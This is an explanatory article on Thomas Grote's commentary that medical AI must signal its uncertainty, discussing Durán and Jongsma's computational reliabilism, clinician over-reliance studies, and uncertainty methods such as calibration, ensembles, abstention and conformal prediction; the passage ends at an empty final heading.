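# Thomas Grote's "Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know"

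## Durán and Jongsma's case for trusting black-box medical AI

*Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know* (2021) is a two-page commentary by Thomas Grote, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* commissioned it as one of several replies to a feature article by Juan Durán of Delft University of Technology and Karin Jongsma of University Medical Center Utrecht. Grote builds on that article to argue that doctors need to know when a model is unsure.

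Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can have good reason to believe a diagnosis from a program whose workings nobody can inspect, provided the program is reliable. They add that this does not by itself give her good reason to treat the patient.

### Black boxes, opacity and transparency

A black-box algorithm is a program, usually a trained model, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner steps they cannot follow. Developers train it on thousands of labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand, then measure its accuracy on other labelled examples. Durán and Jongsma's example is an algorithm that detects skin cancer in medical images. A doctor can read its diagnosis and often verify it, but she cannot explain how the algorithm got from the image to the word "melanoma".

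Durán and Jongsma call an algorithm opaque only when no person or group could survey its steps. If someone halted the classifier in the middle of a run, nobody could reconstruct how it reached its present state, describe that state, or predict the next one. People can't hold enough in memory, and they calculate too slowly and make too many errors. Durán and Jongsma set aside company secrecy and lack of technical training, which can also keep people from looking inside a program.

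The strict sense goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) had already used it to define a process as opaque to a person at a given time if she does not have access to, and cannot survey, all the steps that would justify its result. Opacity therefore depends partly on the person. They grant that a program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to someone who knows the hardware, because she can justify every step.

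Durán and Jongsma use "transparency" to mean methods that try to make an algorithm's inner workings interpretable. These methods typically use a second algorithm, an "interpretable predictor", to show which variables and relations were responsible for the first one's output. For the skin-cancer classifier, the predictor would connect a mole's size, shape and colour with the possible labels, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or a harmless naevus, and might display these connections as a heatmap or a decision tree.

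### The regress argument

Durán and Jongsma deny that such a display can give the doctor the reason she lacks. Call the classifier A, the interpretable predictor P, and the person who relies on P by the letter S. The argument then goes like this:

1. S wants to know how A reaches its outputs. A is opaque, so S turns to P.
2. P gives S something easy to grasp, and S comes to believe that it depicts the inner workings of A.
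3. That belief needs a justification of its own, because P can mislead. It may cluster cases in a biased way, or ignore variables that mattered.
4. P is itself an algorithm, and for all S knows it is as opaque as A.
5. S must therefore show that P is transparent before relying on it, and a further predictor built for that purpose would raise the same doubt.

On this view, transparency only moves the problem from A to P. Durán and Jongsma (2021) later called this the "algorithm regress" in *Response to our reviewers*.

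The worry that P misleads has good support. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes black boxes, but she also distrusts these explanations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. Any less faithful explanation is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which. Even when the explanation and the model agree on outputs, they may calculate them differently. For example, a rule based on race can imitate fairly well a model that predicts rearrest only from age and criminal record, because these are correlated with race.

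Heatmaps have also failed a more basic check. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes how Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps for a trained network with those for an untrained one with random settings. The maps often did not change. A later study found the same with models for medical diagnosis.

The step from "P can mislead" to a regress is weaker, because it assumes that P is opaque, and a decision tree with four branches is not. S still needs evidence that the tree matches A, but can get some by comparing the two on a few thousand cases, without a third algorithm. Durán and Jongsma can't easily reject such evidence, since they go on to hold that tests can justify belief in an algorithm that nobody can survey. If tests are good enough for A, they should be good enough for P. Tests would still leave open whether P and A calculate in the same way, as the example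 of race shows. So explanations added afterwards need checking, and many fail, but the argument does not rule them all out.

The regress has no force against Rudin's own proposal. She recommends building a model that people can follow from the start, which removes the need for the second algorithm, P. One of her examples is a list of three if-then rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data. The list uses only age and number of past crimes, yet it predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program widely used in American courts that uses more than 130 factors. Anyone can run the list on paper, so it is not opaque by the standard that Durán and Formanek apply to "hello world".

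Durán and Jongsma answer Rudin differently, asking whether interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of having AI. This objection assumes that interpretable algorithms are less accurate, and the evidence for that depends on the kind of data. For tables of meaningful variables, Rudin finds little difference between simple and complex models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and her team gained much more from being able to read a model and correct the data. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage for images, though she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing it. In 2023, Grote doubted that very simple models are feasible in clinical medicine and preferred hybrids that join a deep network to interpretable parts.

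Durán and Jongsma's lead example, the skin-cancer classifier, analyzes images, and image analysis is the area where a simple model is hardest to build. Their argument gives no reason to accept a black box for a risk score based on age and a few blood values.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma propose replacing transparency with computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek had developed for computer simulations. It is a version of process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck.

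Durán and Formanek put a simulation where Goldman has the machine. If a person's belief about the results comes from a reliable simulation, the belief is justified. Their probability formulation compares a reliable system with a lucky one. Writing *T* for "the next set of results is trustworthy", it comes to this:

$$P(T \mid \text{the system is reliable}) > P(T \mid \text{an unreliable system got the first set right by luck})$$

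Durán and Jongsma apply this to medical AI. The inequality sets no minimum, and Grote objected in 2023 that a model only slightly better than a poor predecessor would count as reliable. That objection is fair if the inequality is taken alone, but Durán and Formanek also require the process to give trustworthy results "most of the time".

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, drops the comparison but still requires a reliable algorithm to produce true outputs most of the time. To that end, its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of diverse reliability indicators. For Durán, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. The "only if" is new, since in 2018 Durán and Formanek held that reliability was enough for justification but did not say it was necessary. Reliability here is also a propensity to give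 true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, not just a good record. Durán (2026), the published version of the chapter, changes "algorithm" to "algorithmic system" to include the social and technical setting in which people use the program.

"Most of the time" is still a loose standard for medicine. A dosing program that recommends the right dose 99 times out of 100 and a lethal dose the other time would meet it. Durán acknowledges this problem in a footnote to the 2026 text, where he credits Humphreys with observing that errors can be statistically insignificant and still serious.

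### The reliability indicators

A reliability indicator is evidence from outside an algorithm that the algorithm is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four, which Durán and Jongsma adopt. Durán and Jongsma's running example is "dose-AI", an imagined black-box system that calculates chemotherapy doses for different types of cancer. They hold that medical staff may trust a given dose because dose-AI is reliable. They do not apply the indicators to dose-AI one by one, but it is easy enough to do.

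Verification compares a program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with real-world data. The makers of dose-AI would verify it on cases where the correct dose is known, then validate it against records of how patients did on various doses. Durán and Formanek consider these methods together stronger evidence than expert opinion because they are based on mathematics.

Robustness analysis checks whether different models give the same result. Durán and Formanek cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented whole populations linked by travel. Both predicted nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak. Their estimates of the share of people infected differed by 5 to 10%, and the researchers could trace the gap to a simplifying assumption in the population model. For dose-AI, developers would build several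 systems with quite different designs and check whether they recommend similar doses. A dose that only one system recommends may be an artefact of its design.

A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations is the track record of the techniques used in a program. Methods that work tend to survive, and competent programmers learn from the ones that failed. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a machine that gave patients radiation overdoses because of its software. Its makers had tested it too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. Anyone building dose-AI would want to show that it has none of these problems.

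Expert knowledge covers the judgement of the people who choose a system's assumptions and decide what range of results is acceptable. Oncologists would tell the makers of dose-AI which facts about a patient matter, and would notice a dose far outside the usual range. Durán and Formanek call this a rather weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Durán and Jongsma still give it most of their attention, because they think medicine depends so heavily on experts. They also use it to explain why reliability varies from place to place. For example, the reliability of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, differed between Copenhagen and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

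Durán and Jongsma admit that some of these indicators, designed for simulations, need adjusting for AI, but they leave most of that work undone. They also propose transparency as an indicator, calling it "necessary, although not sufficient". Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found this remark hard to reconcile with the rest of Durán and Jongsma's paper.

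The indicators raise a regress of their own. A validation study is useful only if its methods are sound, and someone has to show that they are. Durán and Formanek accept this and require the sources of reliability to be reliable themselves, but they concede in a footnote that they cannot say where the chain ends. Durán and Jongsma told their reviewers that the theory does not inherit the algorithm regress. They are right to the extent that validation, unlike expert approval, ends in what happened to actual patients rather than in another algorithm's output.

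In the 2025 chapter, Durán sorts the indicators into three types. The first, technical performance, covers verification and validation, robustness analysis and the history of implementations. The second, computer-based scientific practice, covers expert knowledge and a new requirement that the algorithm draw on established theories and concepts in its field. The third, the social construction of reliability, is also new and consists of debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities.

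Durán argues for the wider scheme because an algorithm can score well and still not deserve to be believed. Two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal, and it reached about 95% on a standard measure of accuracy. But it had no connection with any account of crime in psychology, law or social science. In a medical example, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The finding was statistically accurate, but doctors reading the score would assume that all the patients had received the same care, and they had not. Seeing the problem required knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma.

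### From belief to treatment

Everything so far concerns epistemic justification, which is good reason to believe a result such as a diagnosis. Normative justification is good reason to act on that result, for instance by giving a drug. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor needs epistemic justification to have normative justification, because she may not treat a patient without reliable knowledge that the treatment is likely to help. But she can be fully justified in believing a result and still not know what she ought to do.

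Their example is an algorithm that predicts late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in preterm babies. Suppose it is reliable and detects a raised risk in one baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to prevent the infection. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects that they consider proportionate only once the baby is certain to develop the infection. Both groups appeal to "safety first", and the clinical data can support either course. Treating early will give some babies drugs they never needed, while waiting will let some preventable infections develop.

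Depending on their values, one patient may want the treatment that adds most to life expectancy, and another the one that involves the least suffering. Durán and Jongsma therefore want a system to rank several suitable treatments and leave the choice to doctor and patient, with either the system or the doctor explaining the risks and side effects. If a system offers only one option, they say, the lack of choice threatens the patient's autonomy, and would do so even if the algorithm were fully transparent. They argue similarly that opacity does not remove doctors' responsibility, since doctors already answer for mistakes made with MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain.

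But the disagreement over the baby is only partly about values. A doctor who would wait at a 10% risk of sepsis might well treat at 60%. How much she should rely on either figure depends on whether the training data contained enough babies like this one, which she can't infer from the algorithm's general reliability.

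## Grote's argument that doctors need to know when a model is unsure

Grote thinks the central problem of medical AI is how physicians can know whether to trust a system's decision. He grants that these systems raise ethical issues, such as overtreatment, defensive medicine and paternalism, but he thinks a problem of knowledge underlies them. In a note to the commentary, he limits his account to the epistemic half of Durán and Jongsma's article and leaves aside the value judgements involved in treatment.

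Two of his three examples fit this diagnosis well. A doctor who can't tell a solid finding from a guess will treat some patients needlessly. Defensive medicine, in which doctors choose whatever protects them from blame, also arises from not knowing who is right. Paternalism fits less well, because a system that ranked treatments by values the patient doesn't share would override her no matter how certain its predictions were.

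Since 2020, Grote and the data scientist Philipp Berens have worked on the link between uncertainty and defensive medicine. In one of their examples, a doctor is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, and an algorithm is about as confident that it is a different one. If both figures were well calibrated, so that judgements made with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time, she could weigh one against the other. But deep networks tend to be overconfident, and a person's "80%" may not mean the same as an algorithm's. So she has to either stick to her own view or defer to the algorithm. Deferring is safer for her, because she will look irresponsible if she overrules the algorithm and is wrong.

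### From opacity to higher-order evidence

Grote argues that doctors need to judge how good a system's diagnosis or risk estimate is so that they can weigh it against everything else they know. Doctors who can't do this, especially novices, become over-reliant and follow the system's advice when it is wrong and their own judgement would have been better.

Grote points out that even when a system is opaque, people chose its data, trained it and tested it. Developers and doctors therefore have higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how far they can rely on a source or a judgement. A mole's ragged border is evidence about the patient, while the classifier's score on last year's cases is higher-order evidence, as is the fact that the doctor reading the image has been awake for 20 hours. Durán and Jongsma's reliability indicators are all higher-order evidence.

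The last step is that doctors also need uncertainty quantification (UQ), which means methods that measure how likely each prediction is to be wrong. This step is a reconstruction from the commentary's title, its note on UQ and Durán and Jongsma's reply. The most likely reason for it is that most other higher-order evidence concerns the system as a whole. For example, a validation study gives the doctor the same number for every patient. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) made a similar complaint in *Second opinion needed*, finding that medical machine learning researchers often neglected the uncertainty of individual predictions.

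### Do doctors follow wrong advice?

Grote later cited two studies to support the claim that faulty algorithms mislead clinicians, one by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues on skin cancer and one on chest X-rays. For the second, *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each doctor saw eight cases, with an X-ray, a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was correct in six cases and wrong in two, which the researchers picked at random for each doctor. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some doctors believed that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

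Among the doctors with less training, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, as did 28% of the radiologists. Another 28% of the radiologists, but only 17% of the other doctors, rejected the bad advice both times. Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy.

These results support Grote's claim about novices, but less strongly than one might think from the percentages. "Both times" means two X-rays, which the doctors read on a web page with no patient at stake. And since every case came with advice, we don't know how many doctors would have made the same mistakes without it. One finding does support Grote's remedy. Doctors often relied on wrong advice but felt less confident about it, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that a tool displaying its confidence could help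 in those cases, though they did not test one.

Experience helps, but it doesn't fully protect doctors from being misled by wrong AI output. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI ratings of breast images impaired radiologists at every level of experience.

Doctors should not simply trust AI less, since its help can make their diagnoses more accurate. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a study in which the developers of PanDerm, an AI for skin images, had 41 clinicians diagnose skin lesions with and without its help. Accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with PanDerm. The least competent clinicians improved by 17%, and the most competent by 6%. A novice is usually right to defer to a model that diagnoses better than they do.

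Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In the experiment in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy was 36% both with and without recommendations from a simulated system that was right 67% of the time. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) reached the conclusion in their title, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

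Grote (2021), in *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies*, proposed a demanding test for the explanations that accompany an algorithm's diagnoses: doctors who have them should decide better than either the doctors or the algorithm alone. The same test can also be applied to an uncertainty signal. PanDerm's probabilities for each diagnosis failed it, because PanDerm scored 81% by itself and the clinicians using it scored 80%. *Man, Machine, or Both?* describes a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which people and computer together outperformed either alone, with less experienced readers gaining most.

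A 2026 study helps explain why the combination is hard to get right. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reported that MIT researchers, with others at Stanford and Columbia, tested several kinds of AI explanation for skin diagnosis. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reported that the users who deferred most to the AI did worst without it. People also deferred more if they saw an explanation before making their own diagnosis. The AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when the symptoms were atypical. So whether the AI or the person is the better judge depends on the case, and the users who most need to know which kind of case they have are the least able to tell.

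### What a 95% average hides

An invented example makes the difficulty exact. A classifier is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Of these cases, 900 are familiar, meaning that they resemble its training data, and it gets 882 of them right (98%). The other 100 are unfamiliar, and it gets 68 of them right (68%). The average combines the two:

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.68 = 0.95$$

The classifier is right 95% of the time on average, but its error rate is 2% for the 900 familiar cases and 32% for the 100 unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar cases make up a tenth of the total but contain 32 of the 50 errors. A doctor who knows only the average will trust the classifier too little on familiar cases and far too much on unfamiliar ones.

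Suppose the doctor, working alone, would be right in 85% of both familiar and unfamiliar cases. She would get 950 cases right if she always followed the classifier and 850 if she always ignored it. If a signal marks the unfamiliar cases, she can follow the classifier on the 900 familiar ones and decide the 100 unfamiliar ones herself, which gives 882 + 85 = 967 right. This is better than either the doctor or the classifier alone, as Grote's test requires.

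The gain depends on the doctor doing better than the model on the cases where it is weak. If she were right in only 60% of the unfamiliar cases and took them over, she would get 942 cases right overall, fewer than if she had always deferred. This is a realistic worry, because some models far surpass doctors. In 2023, Grote distinguished these models, such as one that predicts kidney failure from health records, from models that are roughly as good as a doctor, such as a second reader of mammograms. When a model far surpasses the doctor, a warning should usually lead to another test or a specialist's opinion, and is not a reason for her to prefer her own guess.

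A more careful validation study would not remove the need for a signal. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, set out what a test score can guarantee. If testers draw their cases at random from the population in which doctors will use the model, and keep those cases out of training, the score will probably be close to the model's true accuracy. One standard result of this kind is Hoeffding's inequality, where *N* is the number of test cases and *δ* the size of the gap:

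$$P(|\text{test score} - \text{true accuracy}| \geq \delta) \leq 2e^{-2N\delta^2}$$

With 1,000 cases, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.4%. For the 100 unfamiliar cases, the formula gives no useful limit on the chance of a gap that size. The chance of a gap of 15 points or more is at most 2.2%, so the testers could place the classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar cases between about 53% and 83%. Other formulas give a narrower range, but with 100 cases it will always be wide. The testers know least about the cases in which the classifier does worst, and their headline figure of 95% doesn't show this.

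The guarantee also no longer holds when the population changes. If the classifier is moved to a clinic where 400 of every 1,000 patients are unfamiliar, it will get 588 + 272 = 860 right, so its accuracy will fall from 95% to 86% even though nobody has altered it. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it meets in use is called a distribution shift. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which mutated until many of its early symptoms had lost their predictive value. A doctor who relies on the old validation study gets no warning of such a change, but one who sees a signal for each case would notice that warnings had become four times as common, provided that the signal still worked.

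That proviso matters because a model can do well in tests for bad reasons. Grote describes models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many of them relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a model might treat an X-ray with the usual text on it as familiar.

### Durán and Jongsma's reply

In their published reply, Durán and Jongsma readily accept UQ. They write that they never meant their list of reliability indicators to be complete, and that UQ could join it as one that contributes to the system's overall reliability. They add that UQ cannot secure trust by itself, as they note Grote also says, and has to work with the other indicators.

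They are right that uncertainty estimates need to be combined with the original indicators. A model can attach 99% confidence to a wrong answer, and the doctor looking at the screen can't tell that the number is worthless. Validation, one of the original indicators, requires somebody to collect the answers that the model marked 99% and check how many were correct. Without good evidence of this kind about the system, a doctor has little reason to rely on its confidence score for a particular patient.

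Whether UQ can join the list depends on how a hospital uses it. Suppose the classifier gives no answer in the 100 unfamiliar cases. It then answers 900 cases and gets 98% of them right, so UQ has made the system more reliable, as Durán and Jongsma say. If the classifier instead answers every case and prints its confidence beside each answer, 95% of its answers are right, the same as without UQ. The system's overall reliability hasn't changed, but the doctor now knows which results to check.

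The second use is a problem for computational reliabilism, the view that an algorithm's reliability is enough to justify belief in its outputs. If 95% counts as reliable, this view implies that a doctor is justified in believing every output of this classifier, even one marked "68%". That can't be right, because she has been told that nearly a third of such answers are wrong.

A reliabilist can repair the theory by measuring reliability over a smaller range. Grote and colleagues report such a proposal by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who argues that a process need only be reliable in circumstances similar to the actual case, as long as the range is wide enough to rule out a lucky correct answer. The classifier would then count as reliable for a familiar mole and perhaps not for an unfamiliar one. Grote's uncertainty signal fits this version well, since a calibrated "68%" is a success rate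 among similar outputs. His point is therefore compatible with reliabilism, but the theory has to rate the classifier's reliability on similar cases instead of its overall reliability. Adding uncertainty quantification to a list of evidence about the whole system does not make that change.

Grote and colleagues also raise a broader doubt about the list, because two of the indicators, the history of implementations and expert knowledge, assume that the model enters a field with settled standards for using it. But how much weight a professional should give to an algorithm's estimate is still contested, and the arrival of the models helped unsettle the question. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose some of what it is meant to provide. Durán and Jongsma concede in their reply that how much weight black-box algorithms should have in treatment decisions is an open question.

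Their reply makes doctors mostly responsible for avoiding over-reliance. A doctor should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure, and to understand the input data and its quality. She should also be aware of her own experience and of any decline in her skills. These demands are sensible, but the chest X-ray experiment gives reason to doubt that they are enough. Its radiologists were judging the kind of images they read for a living, and more than a quarter of them still made errors both times the advice was wrong.

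Starke, Drogt and Jongsma have since argued, in *Computer Says*, that a medical AI's output should show how uncertain its predictions are and how far they depend on limited data. They think uncertainty quantification may be enough for this in some diagnostic settings. Where a recommendation also depends on the patient's experiences and wishes, they call for a "scope boundary", a notice that the system lacks this information.

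Grote and Berens also treat the model's uncertainty as only part of the doctor's uncertainty. Their *How competitors become collaborators* (2022) traces over-reliance to four factors: false expectations, miscalibrated uncertainties, the lack of explanations, and the social and technical setting in which doctors use the algorithm. Better uncertainty quantification would directly fix only the second. Their *Uncertainty, Evidence, and the Integration of Machine Learning into Medical Practice* (2023) adds concerns about the quality of the medical data that models learn from. If the doctors who labelled the training images consistently mistook one disease for another, a model will learn their mistake and may repeat it with high confidence.

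## How a model can signal that it does not know, and how well this works

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, quote a Belgian radiologist who complained that AI software "will never say that it doesn't know". Most classifiers do attach a probability to each answer, but they do so even for images unlike anything in their training data.

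### Why the raw probability misleads

A classifier first computes a score for each diagnosis it can give. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With scores $z_1$ to $z_K$ for *K* diagnoses, the probability of diagnosis *k* is:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose the scores for melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and naevus are 4, 1 and 1. Softmax gives melanoma 91% and the other two about 4.5% each. The three figures would add up to 100% even if the image showed a coffee cup, because the formula has no entry for "none of these".

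Softmax also uses only the differences between the scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −9 give melanoma the same 91%. If an unfamiliar image scored low on every diagnosis, the percentages would hide this possible warning from the doctor.

Buettner's *Leveraging Calibrated Uncertainty Estimates for Biomedical Applications* shows two melanomas, one photographed in Barcelona and the other in Sydney. A network classified the first correctly and the second as a harmless naevus, with 99% confidence in both cases.

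### Calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. With *N* predictions in total and $n_b$ in bin *b*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

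Suppose a model is right in 97% of the 600 cases where its confidence averages 99%, and in 70% of the 400 cases where its confidence averages 80%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052.

A useful signal must have a low ECE and also be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. If the classifier in the earlier 1,000-case example printed its average accuracy, 95%, beside every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the doctor would not know which answers to check.

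The easiest way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number before softmax. Developers choose the number using cases they kept out of training. Dividing the scores 4, 1 and 1 by 2 lowers the probability of melanoma from 91% to 69%, but melanoma still has the highest probability. A number that suits one hospital's patients may not suit another's. Buettner reports a re-test of more than 1,000 vision models in which some modern training methods made models underconfident. Recalibration raises the confidence of such models and can leave them overconfident when the data shift.

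### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Kompa and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the case, such as a blurred photograph, and more training data would not remove it. Model uncertainty arises when the model has learned too little about similar cases. A doctor may be able to settle an ambiguous case with a sharper photograph or a biopsy, while a case unfamiliar to the model may need a specialist.

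Developers can separate these two kinds of uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data. Suppose two models estimate the probability that an image shows melanoma. If both estimates are 50%, this suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. If one is 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but the gap between them suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image.

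Entropy puts numbers on this. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy of a probability *p* is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 at complete certainty. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty, and the average of the two models' own entropies measures data uncertainty. The remainder is model uncertainty:

$$\text{model uncertainty} = H\!\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_1)+H(p_2)}{2}$$

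| Predictions | Average | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 95% and 5% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

Kompa and colleagues do something similar with heart disease. They drew 1,000 random resamples from one dataset and fitted a simple model to each. Two patients had fairly close estimated risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for the first and 15.3 for the second. Kompa and colleagues would want more information about the second patient before deciding.

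Training and running five large networks takes about five times as much computation as one. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less. It runs a single network many times, switching off a different random part each time, and measures how much the answers vary.

Neither method catches mistakes learned from mislabelled images. The answers can all be the same wrong diagnosis, and the measured model uncertainty is then almost zero.

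### Abstention and imperfect flags

Developers can use an uncertainty estimate to let a model abstain, meaning that it declines to answer and a person decides the case. In one version that Kompa and colleagues describe, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and an amount *α* in between for abstaining. If the model's leading diagnosis has a calibrated probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the model should abstain whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *α*. With *α* at 0.1, it answers only when it is at least 90% confident. Somebody has to choose *α* by weighing how bad a wrong diagnosis is against the cost of a doctor's time.

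This rule fails if the model gives a 99% confidence score to a kind of case that was missing from its training data. Developers can add a separate check that measures how much a new case differs from that data. Kompa and colleagues give the example of a model that locates organs in MRI scans. It should report high uncertainty for a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored. This condition is easy to detect because the whole image looks different. A rare tumour can be harder to detect because it may change only a small part of the scan.

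Any real flag will therefore miss some cases and raise false alarms. In the 1,000-case example, the classifier gets 98% of 900 familiar cases right and 68% of 100 unfamiliar ones. Suppose a flag refers 70 of the unfamiliar cases to a doctor, along with 45 familiar ones by mistake, and that the referred cases are otherwise typical of their group. The classifier answers the other 885, with an accuracy of:

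$$\frac{855 \times 0.98 + 30 \times 0.68}{885} \approx 0.97$$

About 27 of the original 50 errors still go unflagged. The classifier would also have been right in about 92 of the 115 referred cases, or four out of five, so a busy doctor may start to ignore the referrals. If she decides all 115 herself and is right in 85% of them, about 956 cases are decided correctly in total. The total was 950 without any flag and 967 with a perfect one, so this fairly good flag achieves only about a third of the possible gain.

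A distribution shift lowers accuracy on the unflagged cases even if the flag works as well as before. In the clinic where 400 of every 1,000 patients are unfamiliar, that accuracy falls to 93%.

Abstention also leaves the doctor without advice on what to do next. To address this, Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues (2026) propose a design framework called BODHI (Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble, Inquiring) in *Beyond overconfidence*. Its two principles are curiosity, which means seeking more information when a case is ambiguous, and humility, which means measuring uncertainty and deferring to a person when it is high. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes how such a system might work. One module, the Epistemic Virtue Score, checks whether the model's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports. If it does, the system flags the mismatch and requests a particular test or piece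 of medical history, or recommends consulting a specialist.

A system that asks for the right test would be more useful to a doctor than one that only gives a percentage. But it can only ask at the right moment if its uncertainty estimate is good, so BODHI still depends on the methods above. In March 2026 the team was still building the framework into working systems. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related approach, a language model called ConfiDx trained to recognise cases with too little information for a firm diagnosis.

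### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the doctor a list of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee about how often such lists contain the right one. Developers can add it to a finished classifier, as *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) explains. For a 95% guarantee, a simple version goes like this:

1. Developers set aside, say, 1,000 calibration cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
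2. They give each case a score, 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They put the scores in order and take the 951st smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, they compute the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were true, and list every diagnosis whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.90, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%. A patient with 70% for melanoma, 25% for naevus and 5% for basal cell carcinoma gets the list "melanoma, naevus". As long as new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases,

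$$P(\text{the list contains the true diagnosis}) \geq 0.95$$

This holds no matter how bad the model's probabilities are. The lists get longer if the model is poor or if more certainty is required, as *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out.

The lists can include the correct label even when the model's first guess is wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested the method on cancer classification and found that the list contained the correct label in 79.7% of the cases that the model had misclassified. For one breast cancer patient, the list left open whether the tumour had low levels of the protein HER2 or none, so the doctors knew to order another test before choosing a treatment. The 79.7% has to be interpreted alongside the length of the lists, because a list of every possible label would always include the correct one but would be useless to doctors.

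The guarantee also holds only on average over all patients. Lists that contain the right diagnosis for 98% of the 900 familiar patients and 68% of the 100 unfamiliar ones meet the 95% standard exactly. Kompa and colleagues note that no method of this kind can give the guarantee for each individual patient without further assumptions. It also generally fails to hold after a distribution shift. In the clinic with 400 unfamiliar patients, the lists would contain the right diagnosis for only 86% of patients.

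Developers can calibrate separately for a group they know to be at risk if they have enough cases from it, but often they don't. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to guarantee a low rate of severe errors in three medical imaging settings. The data supported an overall limit of 5% in two of them and a limit of 1% in none. Even if testers see no errors, they need 59 severe cases to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to be as sure that it is below 1%. Testing several claims at once requires even more cases.

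The best way to use such a list is also "underdefined", according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). In the example above, "melanoma, naevus" could mean probabilities of 50% and 49% or 88% and 11%, and a doctor might reasonably treat those two patients differently.

### Do the signals pick out errors?

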